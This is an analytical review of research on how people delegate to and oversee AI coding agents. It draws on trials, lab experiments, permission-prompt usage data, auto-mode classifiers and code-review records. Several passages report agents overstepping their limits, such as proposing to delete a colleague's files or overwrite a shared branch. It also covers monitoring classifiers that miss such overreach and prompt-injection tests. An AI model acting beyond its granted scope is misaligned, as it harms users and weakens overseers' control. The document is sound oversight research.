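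AI also changes which tasks people attempt. Developers in the second trial told METR that they favored work that agents do well. This is probably one reason why the survey respondents felt three times as fast but rated the value of their work at no more than twice what it would have been without AI. Suppose a developer uses AI to fix a bug in an hour and a half and build a dashboard in half an hour. By hand, the bug would have taken two hours and the dashboard ten, so she has done 12 hours' work in two. But she would never have built the dashboard by hand, and if it is worth only as much to her as one hour of ordinary work, she has produced three hours' worth of value in two. METR's trials reduce this problem by having developers name their tasks before the coin flip, but they don't eliminate it, because developers may already be naming tasks they would do with an agent.

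Quality is harder to hold constant. In the first trial, the code had to pass human review in projects with strict standards, and three quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote. They spent 15 minutes on changes after review when they could use AI and 9 when they couldn't, a difference small enough to be chance. The 19% slowdown is therefore the result of delegating with careful checks. In the second trial, some developers reported that their finished work differed when they had AI, for example in the quality of the code or the number of tests they wrote. A task can then look faster because the agent did well or because the developer accepted a lower standard, and we can't tell which from the hours alone. Neither trial's figures include bugs that surface months later.

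## Laboratory experiments on deciding to delegate and on checking

In a laboratory, researchers know the right answer to every task, so they can count the errors people let through as well as the minutes they save. But the tasks are small and artificial, and participants have little at stake. Most of the experiments below are not about software development, so they can help in judging how far the findings about developers extend to other people.

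### Giving the AI the wrong tasks

An experiment that predates today's AI models removed almost all the overhead of delegating, and people still delegated badly. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) had online workers label 100 photographs of animals and objects, choosing from ten labels for each. Some workers could click a button to give a photograph to an image-recognition program instead. They wrote no instructions, never saw the program's answer, and earned five cents for each correct label, whether they or the program had chosen it. They knew how accurate the program was.

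It makes sense to delegate a photograph when you are less likely than the program to label it correctly. The researchers also simulated the reverse arrangement, in which the program passed a photograph to a person whenever its certainty fell below the average accuracy of people working alone. The table combines results from this experiment (449 participants) and a second one (453 participants).

| Arrangement | Photographs labelled correctly |
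|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate | 74.0% |
| People advised to delegate whenever they were not certain | 76.7% |
| Program alone | 77.0% |
| Automatic delegation whenever people were not certain | 77.5% |
| Program that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible division of the work | 89.9% |

Accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher when workers could delegate, a difference that could be due to chance. A worker who delegated all 100 photographs would have done better.

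People delegated sensibly when the photographs were easy. About 2% of workers delegated a photograph that everybody could label, and about 18% delegated one that 70% of people could label. The share stayed near 18% for harder photographs, whether 60% of people could label them or only 20%. Unwillingness to use the program does not explain this, because workers who received the advice in the second experiment delegated 34% of the photographs, compared with 13% without it, but their accuracy hardly improved. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lack "metaknowledge", the ability to judge what they know. In a 2021 follow-up, showing people the right answer after every photograph changed neither how much they delegated nor how accurate they were.

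Poor self-knowledge may be only part of the explanation. Workers who kept a photograph were right 87% of the time when they felt certain and 43% when they felt least certain, so their feelings did contain information. If workers under automatic delegation were also right on 87% of what they kept, the program must have been right on only about 59% of what it received, well below its average of 77%. Some photographs were probably hard for both, and better self-knowledge would not have helped with those. (Workers may have overstated their certainty in order to keep photographs, in which case the program did somewhat better than 59%.)

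*Enhancing AI Use* describes a similar experiment, which varied whether people saw the program's certainty before deciding and whether they learned afterwards if it had been right. Either kind of information alone did not improve the joint result or made it worse. Providing both improved it, and the share of photographs that people delegated rose from about 20% to 29%. In the appendix's analysis of 56,000 decisions, the additional benefit of combining them was clear only in the second half of the session, apparently because people needed practice before they could use a stated certainty.

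### Delegating tasks that are too small

The workers in those experiments knew how good the program was but misjudged themselves. With current chatbots and simple tasks, people judge their own speed well but misjudge the chatbot's. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 people on tasks that take under five minutes by hand, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. In one experiment, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take, and the researchers assigned others to do them with or without a chatbot.

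| Average time per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
| With the chatbot | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Saving | 56 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The actual time saving could be due to chance. On the easier half of the tasks, people took ten seconds longer with the chatbot than without it. Across all the tasks, they spent an average of 49 seconds writing the prompt and 38 seconds dealing with the reply. These two parts of the overhead together took almost as long as doing the task by hand.

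Under the break-even rule, people should keep such tasks. In another of the experiments, participants who could choose used the chatbot on 38% of the easier tasks. A separate group, asked how they would prefer to do the same tasks, chose the chatbot for only 20%. So developers who say they keep small tasks may not always do so. However, the participants had the whole task in front of them as text, and 41% of the prompts were copied from the instructions. A developer with a two-line fix usually has to explain more than these participants did.

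Yu and colleagues describe much of this use as inefficient, but that depends on whether people were trying to save time or effort. Participants assigned to the chatbot rated their effort at 1.74 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 for those working by hand. Some people may knowingly accept a slower method because it is less tiring. In the experiment where participants chose whether to use the chatbot, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who didn't, but they may have used it on the tasks they found harder.

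The third experiment gives some evidence about habit, which the economic models leave out. The researchers had participants do two tasks either with the chatbot or by hand, then let them choose how to do two easy ones. Those who had started with the chatbot used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started by hand, and believed more strongly that the chatbot was faster. So a short period of use made people's judgement worse, at least within one session.

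People might be more careful with an agent, because it can change or delete things. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, tested this with 73 students, who did 16 short tasks in a web application, such as editing a post or deleting a user. One group used the ordinary screens, a second could also ask an assistant to make the change, and a third was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. The second and third groups clicked less, but the three groups averaged 48, 52 and 47 seconds per task, with no reliable difference between them.

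The students used the assistant even when a mistake would destroy data. They sent it slightly more messages per task for deletions than for updates, though the differences between types of task could be chance. About half the variation in use came from differences between students, and even the instruction to rely on the assistant raised average use only modestly. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, too, developers differed far more from one another than activities did. But these students were deleting records in an application built for the experiment, so their willingness to use the assistant for deletions may not carry over to records they need. Dizon and colleagues also point out that a count of messages cannot show whether people worded risky requests more carefully.

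### When people bother to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that accepting wrong AI answers is often a choice, though psychologists have often treated it as a bias that people can hardly avoid. People weigh the effort of checking against the value of a right answer, much as the worker does in the formal model of checking effort. If so, people should accept fewer wrong answers when an explanation makes checking much easier than doing the task alone, and when a right answer pays more.

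The researchers tested this with mazes. A simulated AI chose one of four exits as its answer and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the answer, while others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the mistake. Another group got the path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which took more work to follow.

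The drawn path made no difference to how many wrong answers people accepted in small mazes, where they could easily find the exit themselves. It had no clear effect in mazes of 25 by 25 squares either, but in mazes of 50 by 50 people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw it. Written directions helped no more than having no explanation. In an extreme version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. When the researchers paid 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer on the large mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate.

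If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, people will check an agent's work more closely when a fault is easy to see and when they gain from finding it. A long code change across many files, with a written summary, resembles the large maze with written directions, and a failing test resembles the line that turns blue. The comparison is limited because a wrong path in the experiment always revealed the mistake, while an agent's explanation can be clear and convincing and still omit it.

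### Faster checks of an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of how people check a real agent that browses the web. In the first, employees of a large technology company ran several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. During the same task, another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it".

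The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished work. Participants knew they had to decide whether the answer was correct. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked each statement to a screenshot, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who missed an error often said that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. Participants also took longest with the list, about nine minutes for a wrong answer, compared with seven for the flowchart. Each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of these differences.

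For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Easier checking mostly saved time here, whereas in the mazes it had led people to catch more errors. The cost-benefit account is consistent with both results, because people who find checking easier may check more thoroughly or finish sooner. With only 12 participants, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

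### Accountability and time pressure

Evidence is mixed on whether people perform better when they are made accountable for the result, which should give them more reason to check. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this in an older study of airline pilots, who flew scenarios in which they could miss a problem by relying on the cockpit's automation. Telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But the pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only after the experiment, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Wilkins cites experiments from 2000 and 2017 in which imposed accountability did improve performance.

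Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" seeing signals that they would have expected but that had never appeared. This is a reason for caution about surveys that ask people how carefully they check.

Time pressure is another reason to skip a check. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and asked them to write an essay justifying a decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes. A chatbot was available for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

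With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone, so relying on it was the right decision, at least for the quality of the essay. With 30 minutes, they wrote worse essays than those who began alone and remembered less of the documents. The extra 20 minutes helped the people who began alone a good deal but hardly helped the others. The experiment didn't measure how much anyone checked, but it suggests that people who begin with an AI's answer don't necessarily use spare time to go back to the sources. If that also holds for agents, looser deadlines alone would not produce much more checking.

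### One dangerous command among many prompts

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest experiment on approving an agent's actions. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the experiment. The testers knew only that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

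The testers caught the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, so readers can calculate how often both or neither did.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
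| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have stopped six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so it compares different people. Anthropic does not say whether the command's timing was randomized, and the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who worked quickly and read little. Fatigue could also explain only a small part of the missed commands, because testers approved about five in six even early in a session.

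Even people who aren't tired can have good reason not to read prompts carefully. Suppose reading a prompt properly takes five seconds and one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A person then spends about 83 minutes reading for each dangerous command they encounter, which is worthwhile only if the command would do more than 83 minutes' worth of damage. A developer working on a real project could easily lose more than that. The testers had nothing to lose, since the code wasn't theirs and someone else had set up the environment. After 50 harmless prompts, they also had good reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

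The maze experiment suggests that people with a stake in the result would have done better, so 13.6% may be too low for developers working on their own code. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. The testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, which is not far below the 97% of all permission prompts that Claude Code users approve in ordinary work, so the testers' habits were perhaps not so unusual.

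Anthropic published the experiment to support a change to its own product, and its account does not give the number of harmless commands the classifier blocked in this test. That number matters for the comparison because a classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. The omission doesn't affect the finding that people missed most of the dangerous commands.

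The experiment covers a narrow kind of checking. A plainly dangerous command can be recognised from its text, and the classifier is designed to do that. Neither the testers nor the classifier had to decide whether the agent's finished code was correct. People can also do much better when checking is their main task. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, where it was, participants correctly judged between 39% and 65% of the wrong answers and spent several minutes on each. A permission prompt, by contrast, interrupts someone doing other work, and approving it is the quickest way to return to that work.

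## Usage records: approving what an agent does

In ordinary work, people can avoid most of the permission prompts that the testers in Anthropic's experiment answered one by one. Usage records show how many people avoid these prompts when their own code and data are at risk. The records don't show whether someone who clicks "yes" has read the command.

### Ways to see fewer prompts

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, describes what the agent may do without asking in each mode. The modes and standing rules together give users five main choices.

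| Choice | What the person still does | What the person no longer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | Answers a prompt before most edits, commands and network access | Only harmless steps, such as reading project files |
| Accept edits | Answers prompts for most other commands | Each edit or deletion in the project folder, before it happens |
| Standing rule | Writes the rule once and answers the remaining prompts | Every later command that matches the rule |
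| Auto mode | Answers a few special prompts, and ordinary ones after repeated blocks | Nearly every action; a classifier reviews the riskier ones |
| Bypass permissions | Answers almost nothing | Nearly every action, with no classifier in the person's place |

How much checking a standing rule removes depends on its wording. A rule for "npm test" allows one command, while a rule for any command that begins with "python" allows nearly everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Rules can also add checks. A deny rule blocks a command in every mode, and an ask rule brings back the approval prompt even in auto mode.

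In auto mode, most edits inside the project folder go ahead without review, since version control can undo them. A second AI model, the classifier, checks most other actions using the user's messages and the agent's commands. By default it blocks deployments to live systems, mass deletion of cloud storage and similar actions. After it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to prompting the user for approval. Auto mode saves the time spent answering these prompts, but not the time spent checking the finished code.

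A sandbox also reduces prompts, by having the operating system limit what the agent's commands can reach. It cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%, according to an Anthropic figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). But someone has to configure the sandbox, and a mistake in the configuration can go unnoticed for a long time.

### What experienced users do differently

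Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience, all of whom had signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from about 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it stops.)

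Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts this interpretation but adds no data. In one such interruption from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of recorded sessions with coding agents, a user asked for a change to a README file, the agent began running installation commands instead, and the user stopped it and repeated the request.

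The same figures could also mean less oversight. An agent that doesn't stop for approval can probably do more in one turn. If a turn grew from five actions to ten while interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns, people would be interrupting slightly less often per action. Many interruptions are also unrelated to catching mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone.

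The figures also don't show the same people changing over time. Someone had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750 in the five months between the cut-off date and publication, and people that keen may have preferred auto-approval from the beginning. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's default settings at the time required new users to approve each action.

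Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about permissions and then surveyed 115 others. In the survey, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 40% said they let it run with little active monitoring. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so some people do both, presumably on different tasks. Both interpretations of the usage records are therefore probably right for some of the work, but a count of interruptions can't show how much of the work fits each one.

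### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. If the two figures are comparable, the share of prompts refused fell by more than half. Anthropic takes the August figure as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex, although it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

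The approval rate alone can't prove whether people review requests carefully. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 should be refused. Someone who reads every prompt and refuses exactly those 30 approves 97%. So does someone who refuses 30 at random, but that person stops only about one of the bad requests. Similarly, if the refusal rate falls, people may be paying less attention, or newer models may be proposing fewer bad actions.

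OpenAI's records show that a reviewer that considers every request can approve even more of them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a feature of Codex in which a separate agent replaces the user as approver. Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, so only the actions that would cross its boundary need approval. An illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI covers 10,000 actions:

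- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 of them, or 99%.
- It refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three.

A person who spent five seconds on each of the 720 requests would need an hour to read them all. The reviewing agent approved 99% of the requests, but this doesn't prove that 99% were safe, because the agent makes mistakes too. It caught about 90% of the overeager actions in OpenAI's synthetic tests. Fatigue can't explain its high approval rate, though, because it doesn't get tired of prompts.

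Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which Anthropic contrasts with the 3% of prompts they refuse. The two rates measure different things, because the option for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning" and people use it to ask for changes to a draft. A plan also contains many decisions, so reading it can prevent more wasted work than reading one command. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, prompts that show a single raw command, the most common kind, give people the least information to judge by.

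Better evidence of inattention comes from cases where the dangerous commands are known, such as the experiment in which testers caught 13.6% of them. People also report being inattentive. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permissions questions in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

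Careful reading doesn't always help either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 incident reports the paper analyses. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative. Incident reports leave out sessions in which auto-approval did no harm, so these figures don't measure the risk of using it.

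If people's attention runs out, requesting their approval more often can make them less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that prompts a person five times with one that prompts them hundreds of times. The second may show the person more dangerous actions yet stop fewer of them, because by the three-hundredth prompt the person approves out of habit.

### Rules that allow nearly everything

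Settings are stronger evidence than approval rates that people give up checks to save effort, because a person has to change them deliberately. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule for a whole programming language, such as Python, which in practice allows almost as much. If those are shares of all users, nearly everyone who writes a rule writes a very broad one. If they are shares of the people with rules, about a quarter of all users have a very broad one.

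A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, but this figure is less informative because it includes anyone who did so even once for a harmless test command.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. A "sizable minority" of Codex users there allowed every command that begins with "python", according to Trębacz and colleagues. One user had a rule that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with all approvals switched off.

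These people were mostly trying to stop interruptions, and few can have considered everything a Python program might do, which is a reason not to treat a rule as a considered judgement. Salerno and colleagues make the same point about approvals, which may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference.

More carefully written rules may not solve this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Salerno and colleagues report that people who wrote rules in advance blocked fewer overreaching actions than either people who approved each action or an automated reviewer. These participants set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was running, and then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

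### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for people who would otherwise skip approval prompts. At the time, it advised using the mode in isolated environments. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), with exceptions such as organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy rules.

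The change also reached people who don't write software. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, on the same three plans. The company said it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but the data it published with the August announcement cover only Claude Code.

The new default can add or remove a check, depending on what a person did before. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of prompts that they were starting to bypass them. The classifier has since blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. For someone in bypass mode, auto mode adds a check. But people who have already chosen a default keep it unless they agree to switch, so the change mainly affects people who had left the setting alone and were still answering prompts. For them,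 it replaces a human check with an automated one.

According to the documentation, auto mode also makes Claude more likely to keep working without asking clarifying questions. In the February study, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and Anthropic described these pauses as an important form of oversight. With fewer questions, the user is interrupted less, but the agent has to guess at more of what the user left unsaid.

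The February comparison would be hard to repeat now, because a beginner who never opens the settings runs in auto mode from the first session. High use of auto mode therefore no longer shows that people have come to trust the agent.

### The evidence for the change

Besides the experiment with testers, Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with those that used auto mode. All the sessions had been flagged by its safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to data use. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

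These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. Suppose 60 of the flagged sessions in each mode contain serious harm. If the systems flag 950 sessions in manual mode and 2,500 in auto mode, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the number of harmful sessions is the same. Longer runs in auto mode could lead to more flagged sessions, since they contain more actions that might set off a flag. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

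People also chose their mode at that time. Someone working on a live database had good reason to approve each action by hand, and Anthropic advised them to, so manual sessions may have included more work that could do serious harm. The result fits the finding that testers approved most dangerous commands, but it can't show how much harm the new default prevents.

Selection is as much of a problem for Anthropic's report that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers complete about 25% more pull requests. The people who switched it on while it was optional probably already delegated the most work, and they might have produced more pull requests in any mode. The figure also doesn't measure the value of the changes or the time colleagues spent reading them.

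Anthropic had published a less favourable test in March. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents, but it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the history of a shared branch. Anthropic concluded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

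### What an automated check doesn't know

Outside researchers found many more misses when instructions were vague. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automated checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the user doesn't mention this limit. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files too, and the automated check approves the deletion.

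While the agents worked, the checks approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. The researchers then submitted the same actions again, with and without a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to touch.

| | Out-of-scope actions approved: vague request | Scope stated | Permitted actions blocked: vague request | Scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
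| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The added sentence reduced both kinds of error, but a more capable model did not reliably help. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that was in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions.

The percentages for vague requests don't apply to ordinary work, because the tasks were designed to be ambiguous. When a request named its target directly, the agents almost never went out of scope. The sentences that fixed the problem also came from the answer key, whereas a real user could easily forget a restriction or state it wrongly.

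The result still shows that an approval prompt lets a developer add context that an automated check can't. A developer who reads the command may notice that the files belong to a colleague, even if she never thought to mention it beforehand. In auto mode, she has to write that restriction into the request or a project file in advance, so part of the effort she saves on approvals goes into writing instructions. If she neither reviews the commands nor writes down the restrictions, the agent has to guess what she would allow.

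Other criticism concerns deliberate attacks, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models in bypass mode, so most of the protection in that test came from the models themselves. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about AI tools, argued in March that an AI check is too unpredictable and said he would rather rely on a sandbox. In August, he agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it had still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment and asked for more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version could stop an attack in which a project's ordinary test instructions tell the agent to run a malicious package.

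Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions during high-stakes changes to live systems, and its documentation warns against using auto mode in place of review on sensitive operations. To follow this advice without going back to manual mode, a user can add an ask rule for the few commands that matter most. By default, the classifier also blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved.

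## Code review records: who reads what agents write

A pull request records who reviewed a change, when, and what they wrote. These records cover colleagues' checks of the finished work, whereas permission prompts involve only the person running the agent. The records leave out any reading the developer did before opening the pull request. An approval without comments could also come from a colleague who read every line or from one who read nothing.

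### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 of these developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code, so the researchers regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

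The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as created by AI.

To find out how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after she started using it. They then subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while such colleagues go from 20 to 22, her output has risen by a factor of 1.3 and theirs by 1.1. The comparison attributes the ratio of the two, an increase of about 18%, to AI. The regression that does this for everyone at once is

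log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + level shared by everyone that month + β × (1 if she uses AI, otherwise 0).

The first term is different for each developer, so early adopters' higher productivity beforehand doesn't distort the result. The method assumes that, without AI, adopters' output would have changed in step with their colleagues'. The trends before adoption support this assumption, but they can't rule out that people changed how they worked in the same month they started using AI.

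Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and reached roughly 1.5 times its earlier level with continued use. The rest of the doubling in output happened across all developers in the same months, and the data can't show how much of it was due to AI. Two stricter methods, which never use earlier adopters as a comparison group, put the average effect at only 14% and 18%, and both estimates could be due to chance.

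The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Reviewers had more pull requests to read, and longer ones.

### What happened to human review

The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

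| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only a person's approval, without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Automated review overtook human review within months of the order. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. If the earlier shares in the table apply to early 2025, the number that people commented on rose from about 39 of the 100 to about 65 of the 310, even though the share fell. The number that no other person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

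The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled. Most of the extra code was approved without comment or had no human review.

The decline was not limited to code written by AI. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI work were about as likely to get a human review as the others. After the order, they also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge or closure. When people did review AI work, they seem to have spent more effort on it. (The company applied the labels itself, and the AI work may have been harder in ways the size of a change doesn't show.)

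Long waits gave the company a reason to avoid human review. Before the increase in volume, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented human review took more than about 63 hours to complete. This threshold rose to 114 hours at its peak and was still around 73 in 2026. The equivalent figure for all pull requests peaked at 66 hours and then fell. Reviewers were no faster than before, but the overall figure fell because more pull requests skipped commented review and, late in the period, the company began approving some automatically.

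These review trends come from one company, with no similar company for comparison. Human review declined there as AI work grew, but a company without an output target might have hired reviewers or accepted longer waits.

### Open-source AI projects

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined 2,135 public GitHub repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests. A pull request counted as reviewed if a person other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks.

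The researchers looked for three traces of AI: notes that tools add to saved changes, such as "Generated with Claude Code"; pull requests opened by an agent's own account; and branch names that begin with a tool's name, such as "codex/". They found at least one trace in 17% of pull requests in the second quarter of 2026. The true share is higher, because inline suggestions leave no trace and Codex's command-line version adds no note by default. Some projects also merge all the changes in a pull request as one, which can erase the notes. Undetected AI work ends up in the comparison group, so if people review AI work less than other work, the measured gap will be too small.

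| Merged pull requests | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | June 2026, weighted by contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 78% | 79% | 78% |
| AI detected | none found | 71% | 78% |
| From 42 high-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 44% |

The 42 accounts are separate from the other two groups. Among the remaining pull requests, people reviewed the AI work less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points over the nine months. But this gap disappears in the last column, which weights each repository by its number of regular contributors instead of its number of pull requests.

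Suppose one project has 18 contributors and reviews 80 of its 100 AI pull requests, while another has two contributors and reviews 40 of its 100. Counting pull requests equally gives a review rate of 60%. Weighting by contributors gives 76%, because 18 of the 20 contributors work on the project that reviews more. The first rate describes the typical AI pull request, and the second is closer to what the typical contributor sees. Both are correct, but only the first supports the claim that people review AI work less. So a few projects with small teams and a lot of AI work probably account for much of the measured gap.

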